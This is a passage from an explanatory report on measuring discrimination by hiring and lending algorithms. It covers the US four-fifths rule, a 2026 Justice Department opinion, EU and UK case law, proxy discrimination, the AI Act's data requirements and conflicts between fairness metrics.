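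The small employer in the first row falls below the four-fifths threshold, but the gap is not statistically significant. One more successful woman would raise the ratio to 0.80, which meets the threshold. The large employer in the last row has a ratio well above four-fifths, but its gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% range is useful because it shows both how large the disparity could be and whether chance could explain it. In the first row, the range includes both a severe disparity and none, while in the last it includes only small disparities.

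The ratio is especially unreliable for small groups. If a fair coin decided every application, two groups of 20 would produce an impact ratio below 0.8 about 46% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early quantitative study of the guidelines, found that the rule can often produce large errors, both by flagging employers whose selection is even-handed and by missing real disparities at others.

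Significance tests have the opposite weakness. With enough applicants, as on a large job platform, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so its practical significance matters too. To equal the men's selection rate, the large employer would have had to select 1,000 more women, and the small employer three more. A court might consider 1,000 lost jobs serious, or it might consider a difference of two percentage points trivial, and no formula determines which view it should take.

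Analysts often use Fisher's exact test when groups are small, because the z formula is only an approximation. The test takes the totals as fixed, here 20 men, 20 women and 17 people selected, and calculates how often choosing 17 people at random would produce a gap at least as wide as the real one. If 10 men and 7 women were selected, that would happen 52% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that sex affected selection.

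Watkins and colleagues note that courts regard both Fisher's test and the chi-squared test as reliable, although they occasionally give conflicting results. (For two groups, the basic chi-squared statistic is z squared.) Suppose the employer selects 9 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women. The chi-squared test gives a probability of 4%, which is significant at the usual 5% level, and Fisher's test gives 8%, which isn't. A tool should fix the choice of test before anyone sees the result, because one that runs both and reports whichever suits its user would be of little value in court.

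The guidelines never made four-fifths a legal boundary. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in AI selection tools, and Chien and colleagues quote the agency calling the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, add that courts and developers use these tests for different purposes. A court uses the test to decide whether an existing practice deserves further scrutiny, while a developer who adopts it as a fairness metric tunes the model to pass it. A model tuned to reach a ratio of 0.81 on one dataset may well fall below 0.8 on next month's applicants, and reaching that ratio does not show whether the model's criteria are job related.

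### Scores and prices

A system that produces a score has no selection rate until somebody sets a cut-off. Analysts can use the standardised mean difference to compare the groups' scores directly. This is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If men average 680 and women 660, with a standard deviation of 80, the standardised mean difference is 0.25.

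The impact ratio from those same scores depends heavily on the cut-off. If both groups' scores follow a normal distribution, a cut-off of 600 admits 84% of men and 77% of women, for a ratio of 0.92. At 680 the ratio is 0.80, and at 840, which about 2% of men reach, it is 0.54. A vendor who tests a model at a low cut-off can therefore accurately report a higher ratio than a customer will get at a higher cut-off.

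For prices, the natural measure is the gap in percentage points, before and after a regression controls for factors such as the borrower's credit score and the length of the loan. If women pay an average of 7.4% on car loans and men pay 7.0%, the gap is 0.4 percentage points, or about $80 a year on a $20,000 loan. The four-fifths rule does not apply to interest rates, so the ratio of the two rates, 0.95, can't be judged against the rule's 0.8 threshold. It also makes sense to test approvals, since a lender that refuses most of its riskier female applicants may show no price gap between the men and women it approves.

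### How a rule of thumb became a "disparate impact" metric

Much of the software that computes the impact ratio calls it "disparate impact", which is the name of the whole legal theory. Watkins and colleagues trace this usage to a 2015 computer science paper by Michael Feldman and others, and reconstruct how the wording of the guidelines became the paper's formula. Under that formula, a data set has disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is no more than 0.8 times the majority's.

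Under the guidelines, certain federal agencies will generally take a low ratio into account as evidence. The first change turns this evidence into a definition, which leaves out the agencies and the later steps of the legal test. Next, selection for a job becomes any favourable outcome, so the rule seems to also cover loans or bail. Race, sex and ethnic group then become any characteristic with two values, so several racial groups have to fit into two categories. After that, the majority replaces the group with the highest rate as the comparison group. Finally, somebody applies the formula to a data set, and whoever is in the data becomes the comparison pool.

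The third and fourth changes can reverse a result. Suppose white applicants are the majority, and an employer selects 60% of Asian applicants, 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. Under the guidelines, the rate for Black applicants is divided by the highest rate, which gives an impact ratio of 0.70. Dividing by the majority's rate instead gives 0.84. If the software merges equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants into a single "non-white" group, that group's rate is 51% and its ratio to the white rate is 1.02, so the disparity no longer shows.

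Watkins and colleagues also point out that the ratio changes when the programmer counts rejections instead of selections. If a lender approves 98% of men and 96% of women, the ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 0.98, but women are twice as likely as men to be refused.

Six of seven fairness tools surveyed in February 2022 suggested an 80% threshold. The seventh, Microsoft's Fairlearn, called the measure a "selection rate ratio" and left the threshold to the user. The documentation for Audit-AI, from the hiring company pymetrics, described 0.80 as a "legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas, an open-source toolkit, applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics too, including false positive rates, and presented a system within that range as passing the audit. FairPlay's mortgage monitor used thresholds of 80% and 90%, although the 80% guideline concerns employment. One data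 scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn took the 80% figure from IBM's AI Fairness 360 instead.

The four open-source tools in the survey had more than 600,000 downloads in total. This shows how far the terminology had spread, but not how many people relied on it for a legal decision. Vendors may have revised their documentation since the survey.

Watkins and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. They themselves report that regulators with limited resources have used the four-fifths rule outside court, and a regulator's decision to investigate matters a great deal to the company. But their main objection is right, because a tool that prints "no disparate impact" gives the result of a three-step inquiry after performing only part of the first step.

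### Showing that a practice is job related

At the second step, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job. The Uniform Guidelines call this validation and recognise three kinds of evidence. Criterion-related evidence shows that scores predict or correlate with important elements of job performance. Content evidence shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct evidence shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job, such as spatial reasoning.

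Software is most useful for the first kind. In the warehouse example, 75 of the 85 people the tool advanced would do the job well (88%), compared with 45 of the 115 it rejected (39%), so the tool clearly predicts job performance to some degree. But it also rejects half of the capable women and only a quarter of the capable men, so an employer could prove the tool useful and still have trouble proving that using it in its present form is necessary.

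A real employer would seldom have the second figure. Statisticians can adjust for the missing results, and the guidelines require the employer to document any such adjustment. The measure of performance can also be a problem. If supervisors rate women unfairly, a model that predicts the ratings accurately will reproduce the unfairness, and the correlation will look excellent. Someone who knows the workplace has to judge whether the ratings can be trusted. A person also has to compare the content of a test with what the job involves.

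The third step calls for similar comparisons between the existing practice and possible replacements. Software can generate and test many alternative models, but the parties will still argue about whether one that costs more, or predicts slightly less well, meets the employer's needs.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the EEOC that the agency's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The EEOC's chair had asked for the opinion in February. The office accepts that Title VII allows disparate-impact claims, but argues that they should serve only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

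Its central argument is that nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears liability for disparities will be tempted to adjust its decisions by race. The office cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed a part of the Voting Rights Act concerned with discriminatory results. The office would reinterpret all three steps of the Title VII test to avoid a conflict with the Constitution.

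| Issue | The usual reading of Title VII | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Applicants must tie the disparity to a particular practice | The same, with strict proof from the first court filing onwards and no duty on employers to find the cause |
| Business necessity | The employer must prove that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | Tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively job related; a rational or helpful practice is enough |
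| Alternatives | Applicants must show an alternative that meets the employer's needs | The alternative must be equally effective, including on cost; if that is reasonably debatable, the applicants lose |

The second change matters most for software. The warehouse tool predicts performance well enough to meet the office's standard easily, and a much cruder tool would also meet it. The office also considers the guidelines' validation rules unlawful. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and argues that these demands push employers towards race-based decisions as a cheaper way to avoid legal trouble.

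Several groups replied within weeks. In *The Office of Legal Counsel’s Opinion on the “Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability”* (2026), the National Women's Law Center objects that the existing test forbids only unjustified practices, not disparities alone. Former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on 1 July, summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, since its original text also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also argue that *Callais* arose from deliberate, race-based redistricting and has little to do with hiring tests, and that the office cites no evidence that employers generally respond to the law by making race-based decisions.

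The office has good reason to ask for a specific cause, because the statute already requires one. Its reading of business necessity is much harder to reconcile with the text. Congress required employers to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, and a presumption in the employer's favour comes close to undoing what Congress did in 1991. *Griggs* is also a problem for the office, because the employees won that case even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office answers that the risk of intentional discrimination was serious, which is a reasonable argument because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court wrote that a lack of discriminatory intent would not excuse such a test.

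The opinion does not bind the courts, but it may influence them in time. SHRM's *DOJ opinion calls disparate impact theory unconstitutional* quotes Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer, who suspects that the Justice Department is looking for a suitable case to take to the Supreme Court. He thinks it might be one in which an employer had a rational reason for its test but lost because it lacked a proper validation study.

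Labour economists told Bloomberg Government (*DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026) that fewer new clients had sought broad audits in recent years, but they advise employers to keep collecting data. Economists who sell such analysis stand to benefit from this advice, but it seems sound, because an employer that deletes its records loses the means to defend itself. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, said that courts are unlikely to hear disputes over today's decisions before the president's term ends, and that a new administration may by then have returned to the old priorities.

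The opinion also does not extend to age discrimination. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims by older workers in 2005, under a separate statute, and the office reasons that age does not raise the same constitutional problem as race. An employer that stopped all testing of its hiring software because of the opinion would therefore still be open to age-discrimination claims, even if the courts adopted the office's view of Title VII.

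## What do EU and UK law ask that a metric cannot settle?

EU and UK courts handle indirect discrimination claims in steps similar to those of a US disparate impact case. The claimant must show that an apparently neutral rule, which UK law calls a provision, criterion or practice, puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The employer or lender must then justify the rule. Neither the EU directives nor the UK's Equality Act contains an equivalent of the four-fifths rule, and the courts have not created one.

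### What counts as a particular disadvantage?

*Seymour-Smith* (1999) is the leading case on how large a statistical gap must be. UK workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The impact ratio is 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule, but women were 38% more likely than men to fail the condition. The European Court of Justice said these figures did not appear to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified. It added that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted over a long period, and left the decision to the UK courts. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords, looking at figures for several years, found the disadvantage large enough but accepted the government's justification.

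*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) collects figures from other EU cases. The Court found a presumption of discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the people a rule disadvantaged, while one of its Advocates General thought 60% would probably be too low. These percentages are hard to turn into a threshold, because if 80% of a company's staff are women, about 80% of the people disadvantaged by a rule that affects staff at random will also be women. In *Seymour-Smith* the Court said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and women who could and could not meet the condition, but the paper shows that it has often looked only at those who could or only at those who could not.

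The Court decided *CHEZ* (2015) without relying on a percentage. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court held that a disadvantage need not be serious or obvious to be "particular" if it falls mainly on people of a given ethnic origin. It also allowed a claim by a local shopkeeper who was not Roma but had the same trouble reading her meter. Software that sorted customers by ethnicity would have placed her in the comparison group. British law has expressly allowed claims like hers since 2024.

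*Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a test that civil servants had to pass to become eligible for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could explain the gap. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain it. The employer could still defend itself by showing that a particular candidate had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not finishing the test. The ruling helps people rejected by an opaque model, because they can challenge the model's use without working out which variable disadvantaged them.

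Claimants can also succeed without statistics. In *Meister* (2012) the Court of Justice said they may establish indirect discrimination "by any means". For example, a German rule that favoured applicants who had done compulsory military service plainly disadvantaged women, since only men had to serve. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) describes a Dutch student whose university used face recognition software in online exams that often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treated her experience, together with published research on similar software, as enough to require the university to disprove discrimination, which it later did.

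Evidence about design can serve the same purpose. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a food delivery platform that ranked its riders by reliability. According to *Counterfactual fairness*, a case study of the ranking, the software protected riders' scores after an accident at work or a fault in the platform. The court concluded that the platform ignored some other reasons for absence by choice, not because of a technical limitation.

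### The argument that fairness cannot be automated

Wachter and colleagues argue from cases like these that no program should decide whether a system discriminates. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. EU law leaves its main terms open. Courts decide in each case how far the contested rule reaches, whom it disadvantages, who is in a comparable situation, how large the disadvantage must be and what evidence to accept.
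2. Legislators left the terms open on purpose. Directives set minimum standards that member states carry out in their own law, and judges can then take account of local history and politics.
3. A program needs fixed terms. Before it can label a hiring tool fair, somebody has to write the groups, the comparison pool and the threshold into the code.
4. Developers have no democratic authority to settle these questions for everyone, and they could pick whichever metric flatters their own system.
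5. Courts will nevertheless need statistics more than they used to, because people seldom see how an algorithm treated anyone else. Software should therefore produce standard evidence and leave the verdict to judges and regulators.

The second claim is the easiest to dispute, because some of the variation in the case law looks more like inconsistency than sensitivity to context. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues criticise the Court for rarely stating the principle behind its comparisons. Wachter and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by asking for consistent procedures, though not consistent outcomes.

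Leaving these choices to judges also creates a practical difficulty. A company has to decide whether to launch a hiring tool long before any court sees it, and most tools will never reach one. Its compliance officer must choose a comparison pool and decide what size of gap is worrying. The argument for leaving these choices to judges is a good reason not to print "lawful" on a report, but a much weaker reason not to set an internal threshold for calling in a lawyer.

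Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues argue that programmers can encode parts of a statute as a tree of rules and exceptions, but that judges also reason about what equality is for. They discuss *YS v NK*, in which a pensioner challenged a cut to certain large pensions that mostly affected men. The Advocate General traced the imbalance to men's higher earnings and greater share of management jobs. Because the cut did not worsen existing inequality between the sexes, she thought it needed less justification. Under demographic parity, the same gap would get the same score whichever sex it hurt.

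The paper subtitled "Why the Law is not a Decision Tree" concludes that compliance "cannot translate into a single threshold or fairness metric". That seems right, but the subtitle implies a broader claim. Courts take the questions in a recognisable order, and many cases are not hard. Software could follow that order and record who answered each question, even where it cannot supply the answer.

### Demographic disparity, with and without conditions

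The statistic that Wachter and colleagues recommend starts from the make-up of the two groups that a decision creates. For women applying for a job:

D = women rejected ÷ everyone rejected

A = women selected ÷ everyone selected

demographic disparity = D − A

The result is zero exactly when men and women have the same selection rate. Conditional demographic disparity repeats the calculation among people who share some attribute, such as the job they applied for, and then averages the results, giving more weight to larger categories:

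conditional demographic disparity = Σ (nᵣ ÷ n) × (Dᵣ − Aᵣ)

Here r is a category, nᵣ is the number of applicants in it, and n is the total number of applicants. Averaging reduces the risk of reporting a chance gap in one small category as discrimination.

The earlier example of 1,000 applicants for two jobs gives these figures:

| Applicants | Women among the rejected (D) | Women among the selected (A) | D − A |
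|---|---|---|---|
| Both jobs | 290 of 650 (44.6%) | 110 of 350 (31.4%) | 0.13 |
| Job A | 50 of 250 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) | 0 |
| Job B | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0 |

The disparity of 0.13 falls to 0 once the analyst conditions on the job. Wachter and colleagues show the same effect with real figures from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. In the six departments they analyse, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted. Conditioning on department changes these shares to 40% and 42%, a small gap in women's favour.

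They prefer this measure to a cruder test that they find implicit in many EU judgments, which checks whether the protected group makes up most of the people disadvantaged. That test would miss the overall disparity in the table because women are fewer than half of those rejected. It works even worse for minorities. If a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees disadvantages all 10 Black employees, it can pass the test by also disadvantaging 10 white employees.

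However, D − A also shrinks when a group is small. Suppose 1,000 white people and 10 Black people apply for a job, and the employer selects 500 white applicants and no Black applicants. Black applicants are 2% of those rejected and 0% of those selected, so D − A is only 0.02. A tool that reports this measure should print the selection rates beside it, and any threshold for D − A should vary with group size.

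### Who may decide that the job is a proper condition?

According to Wachter and colleagues, courts must decide which conditions are reasonable, and *Bilka* (1986) shows how much can depend on the choice. A German department store excluded most part-time workers, most of whom were women, from its pension scheme. An analyst who conditioned on working hours would have compared women with men separately among part-timers and full-timers, and most of the disparity would have vanished. But the rule under challenge was the one that treated workers differently according to their hours. The store also submitted figures showing that women received 81.3% of its pensions although they were 72% of its workforce. The Court still treated the exclusion as potentially discriminatory and left the store to justify it.

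The choice of condition can also change who has to prove what. If the analyst conditions on the job at the start and the gap disappears, the claimant may lose before the employer has to justify anything. If the court treats conditioning on the job as part of the employer's explanation, the employer bears the burden of proof. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* compares the choice of conditions to the legal step of justification and warns that conditioning on a proxy can hide a disparity.

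In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose a narrower rule for choosing conditions. Working from US law, they aim to measure "unjustified" disparities by comparing similarly qualified people, whatever else the decision-maker took into account. In the applicant table, the analyst would need to know whether the women who applied for job B were as well qualified as the men selected for job A. This is a better starting point than controlling for everything in the model, but it depends on a fair measure of qualification.

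Until a court rules, the company will in practice choose the condition, so it should record who chose it and why, and report the gap with and without it.

### Can accuracy justify a disparity?

An employer can usually name a legitimate aim for a hiring tool, such as finding people who will do the job well, although saving money alone is unlikely to be enough. It is harder to show that the tool is appropriate and necessary. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker argues that an accurate model will often meet this test, because human recruiters are unlikely to predict performance as accurately.

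In *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, Kelly-Lyth (2023) thinks courts should examine more closely what the model predicts. She imagines a model that favours applicants who speak slowly, use active verbs and play certain sports, because people with these traits earned good reviews and quick promotions. Biased managers may have awarded those promotions, so she suggests courts could ask the employer to explain why the traits matter for the job.

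Kelly-Lyth acknowledges that EU case law doesn't yet clearly require that explanation. Hacker's argument is also strongest for outcomes that managers can't easily distort, such as how many parcels a worker packs.

### When a proxy makes discrimination direct

An employer cannot justify direct discrimination by showing that its predictions are accurate. EU and UK law allow direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions, such as a genuine requirement of the job, although both treat age more leniently. In *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court of Justice struck down the use of sex in setting insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

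Most writers have treated algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that this focus is too narrow, and that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. Leaving sex out of the model's inputs is not a complete defence. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) explains that UK courts look at whether the protected characteristic was the reason for the treatment, and do not require a bad intention.

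The standard UK example is *James v Eastleigh* (1990). A council let people of state pension age swim free, when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James, aged 61, had to pay and his wife did not. The rule never mentioned sex, but between those ages it disadvantaged only men, so the House of Lords held that it discriminated directly. UK judges call this an exact correspondence, which requires that the rule affect only men but not that it affect every man.

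Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, find the EU approach somewhat broader. The Court of Justice looks for an inextricable link between the criterion and the protected characteristic, such as the link between pregnancy and sex. It has said that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious or political signs may discriminate directly on grounds of religion, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. The claimant must also show that the criterion significantly influenced the outcome, because a model may be able to infer someone's sex without using it in a way that disadvantages them.

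Software can look for possible direct proxies, but correlation scores are a poor guide to them. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues tested *Adult*, a standard dataset from the 1994 US census, with a measure that runs from 0 for unrelated variables to 1 for interchangeable ones. The variable for a person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271 against sex. But nearly everyone recorded as a husband was male and nearly everyone recorded as a wife was female, so a model that penalised wives would almost certainly be using a direct proxy for sex. The overall score was low because the other categories, such as "unmarried", contained both sexes.

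The opposite error is also possible. All 23 people in the dataset who were born in Laos belonged to the same racial category, but a court would probably not accept country of birth as an inextricable proxy, because in *Jyske Finans* (2017) the Court of Justice refused to presume that each country has a single ethnic origin.

A combination of variables can also be a direct proxy. If a boys' school began admitting girls in 2000, attendance alone is weak evidence of an applicant's sex today, but any applicant over 50 who attended is a man. It is unclear how complicated a combination the courts would accept. A model that adds up hundreds of weak signals will usually disadvantage some men as well as many women, which under the UK test suggests indirect discrimination. A claim of direct discrimination is therefore probably not promising for most statistical proxies, but it is for a model that marks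 down graduates of women's colleges. A tool that Amazon developed reportedly did this, though Amazon says it never used the tool.

Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue that discrimination is direct when the decision-maker regards the characteristic as a reason for treating someone badly. A model does not regard anything as a reason in the way a manager does, so on their account using a proxy the model has learned may be indirect discrimination, unless a person chose the proxy for what it reveals. Judges often ask whether the claimant would have fared better but for her sex. Some critics doubt that anyone can imagine a person's sex changed and the rest of her life the same. Courts still use such comparisons, so a claimant can too.

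### Two characteristics at once

A tool can look fair for each characteristic and unfair for a combination. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants selected | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Black applicants selected | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Total | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |

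Demographic parity holds for race and for sex, but the selection rate is 30% for Black women and 50% for both white women and Black men.

EU law offers Black women little help when a rule disadvantages them only through the combination of race and sex. In *Parris* (2016), an Irish college's pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Mr Parris had been with his partner for about 30 years but could not have met the deadline, because Ireland did not yet recognise same-sex partnerships. The Court of Justice held that if a rule does not discriminate by age alone or by sexual orientation alone, it cannot discriminate through the two combined.

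Critics have objected that this leaves some of the worst-affected people unprotected. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency recognises discrimination based on sex combined with another characteristic, but it covers only pay. The Equality Act has a section on direct discrimination because of two characteristics combined, but ministers did not bring it into force with the rest of the Act.

A company still has good reason to test combinations of protected characteristics, since it may find a fault it would want to correct anyway. But the groups soon become small. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that standard metrics often flag differences that are mostly noise when combined groups are small. It proposes choosing a statistical test that suits the group's size and reporting the smallest disparity the data could reveal. If the sample includes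 only 12 disabled women over 50, the result may be inconclusive.

### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Providers must document where the data came from, how they prepared it and what they assume it measures. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. It must also suit the setting where people will use the system, so a recruitment model trained only on applicants in Milan may need more data before an employer uses it in Helsinki.

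The duty to check this data for bias covers discrimination that EU law prohibits and biases likely to harm health and safety or damage fundamental rights. Article 10 does not specify a metric. To determine which discrimination is prohibited, the provider has to consult the directives and the cases, which leave terms open to interpretation.

A draft European standard, prEN 18283, is meant to fill in some of the detail. Its working title is "concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems". CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are preparing it alongside other standards for the Act. Once finished, it could give providers shared definitions and an accepted set of measurements to choose from.

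A provider who follows the finished standard will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but only if the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption will apply only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still bring a claim under national equality law. A compliance officer should check the standard's current stage with CEN and CENELEC before citing it, and should not describe a tool as certified against a draft.

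### Data bias profiles

There is no settled method for Article 10, so providers may be tempted to count the women or ethnic minorities in their data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested whether underrepresentation is the main danger. They deliberately damaged five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images, then trained ordinary models on them.

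They introduced three kinds of bias, separately and together. To create underrepresentation, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, as if biased managers had marked good workers as bad. They also strengthened or weakened the proxies, measuring their strength by how well a separate model could predict group membership from the other variables. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

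Underrepresentation did less harm than researchers usually assume, while label bias combined with strong proxies could be much worse. A model can often learn what makes a good worker from men's records and apply it to women. But if the records wrongly mark capable women as failures, and other variables reveal who is a woman, the model can learn to reject women.

Ceccon and colleagues used these findings to build a data bias profile, a set of scores for the different kinds of bias in a dataset. In a case study on well-known datasets, the profile helped predict which would lead to discriminatory results and where corrections would be useful. They present the profile as a proof of concept.

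Its weakest point is probably label bias. The researchers knew which labels they had changed, but a real provider does not know which poor performance ratings were unfair. Their undamaged test data may also contain old biases, since one dataset's reoffending records depend partly on whom the police arrest. Representation still matters despite these results. In a study of commercial face analysis software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women, whom Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues describe as underrepresented in the data behind such systems.

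The experiments still suggest that the provider of a recruitment model should find out who assigned the performance ratings, and whether they rated men and women by the same standard, before spending money on more CVs from women.

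## When do fairness metrics and bias corrections conflict with the law?

An employer that finds a disparity in its hiring software has to choose which metric to improve and how. If one group has a larger share of qualified applicants than another, improving one metric usually worsens another. Some standard corrections are unlawful because they treat applicants differently by race or sex.

### A screen without errors can fail the four-fifths rule

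Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 60 of group A and 30 of group B are qualified. A screen that made no mistakes would select exactly those 90 people. Its false positive and false negative rates would be zero for both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds, but its impact ratio would be only 0.5.

To reach 0.8 while still taking 60 people from group A, the employer must select 48 from group B, 18 of them unqualified. If there are only 90 places, it must take 50 from A and 40 from B, rejecting ten qualified people and selecting ten unqualified ones. The table compares these screens with three others.

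| Screen | Selected, A and B | Impact ratio | False negative rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Share of those selected who are qualified, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60, 30 | 0.50 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Extra places for B | 60, 48 | 0.80 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 26% | 100%, 63% |
| Only 90 places | 50, 40 | 0.80 | 17%, 0% | 0%, 14% | 100%, 75% |
| Equal error rates | 56, 38 | 0.68 | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 86%, 63% |
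| Accurate score, one cut-off | 60, 20 | 0.33 | 10%, 40% | 15%, 3% | 90%, 90% |
| Coin toss | 50, 50 | 1.00 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 60%, 30% |

The accurate score puts each applicant's chance of being qualified at either 90% or 15%, and those estimates are right for both groups. The employer selects everyone at 90%, which is 60 people from A and 20 from B. Applicants with the same chance of being qualified are treated the same, but qualified members of B are four times as likely to be rejected because a larger share of them are rated at 15%. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that accurate estimates should be expected to produce such differences in error rates when the groups' underlying risks differ.

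The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people the screen selects, and f the share of unqualified people it selects. Then:

selection rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

If t and f are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is:

(p₁ − p₂) × (t − f)

The gap in selection rates is zero only if the groups have the same share of qualified people, or if the screen selects qualified and unqualified people equally often. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, conclude that when those shares differ, only a random classifier can equalize both selection rates and error rates across groups. Even to reach an impact ratio of 0.8 here with equal error rates, the screen would have to select unqualified applicants nearly half as often as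 qualified ones.

A screen that sometimes selects unqualified people also can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable selections when the groups differ, as the fourth row shows. The dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, was about this conflict. Bargh and colleagues explain that its designers had aimed for equally reliable predictions, while its critics found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants.

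### What if the label is wrong?

These figures assume that the label "qualified" is accurate. Suppose instead it means that past supervisors gave similar workers good ratings, and that they underrated 18 capable members of group B. Then 48 members of B could do the job. The screen "without errors" rejects 18 of them, while the version with an impact ratio of 0.8 selects only capable people.

The spreadsheet looks the same whether or not the ratings are biased, and error rates can't show the bias because the analyst counts errors against those same ratings. The impact ratio doesn't depend on the ratings, so it can show a gap in selection rates, but not whether the gap is justified. Bargh and colleagues regard mortgage repayment records as fairly objective labels, but warn that past hiring decisions may not be.

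Sometimes a better label is available. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) describes a health care algorithm that predicted patients' medical spending to find those who needed extra help. Black patients used less care than equally ill white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. When researchers predicted chronic illness instead, the disparity shrank substantially and the model remained highly predictive.

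### Which metric does each legal test favour?

The first step of a disparate impact claim relies mainly on selection rates, as do most indirect discrimination cases in Europe. Group B could probably get past that step in a claim against the error-free screen. The employer's defence depends more on whether scores predict performance and mean the same thing for each group, which is closer to calibration. The screen does very well on that point, provided the ratings are sound.

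*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) divides a protected characteristic's influence on a prediction into causal routes, such as race affecting education and education affecting the score. Somebody must then decide which routes business necessity justifies. If it justifies none, the prediction has to satisfy demographic parity. If it justifies all of them, the prediction only has to be equally reliable for each group. Along a justified route, the effect on the prediction should equal the effect on the real outcome, so a model that exaggerates the importance of education would fail. The method needs a causal diagram without hidden common causes, and opponents in a lawsuit are unlikely to agree on one.

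No group metric measures disparate treatment. A job applicant rejected because of her race has a claim even if every group has the same selection rate.

Equal error rates are rarely the legal question in hiring or lending, where the complaint is that someone didn't get the job or the loan. Unequal error rates may still be a useful warning. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness. For the accurate score in the table, that ratio is 6 to 6 for group A and 2 to 12 for group B.

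Error rates matter more when a system is used to decide whom to suspect. If a benefits agency flags claims as possible fraud, honest claimants can reasonably compare themselves with honest claimants from other groups. If the agency flags 2% of honest claimants in one group and 6% in another, those in the second group are three times as likely to face a needless investigation, whatever the true fraud rates. Selection rates alone would not show this difference. Bargh and colleagues criticise a legal framework for profiling algorithms because it recommends comparing selection rates without mentioning error rates.

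Face recognition raises the same issue, because a false match can lead the police to stop the wrong person. Comparing false match rates between groups is an obvious first step for a force that, like South Wales Police, has a duty to look for bias by race and sex.

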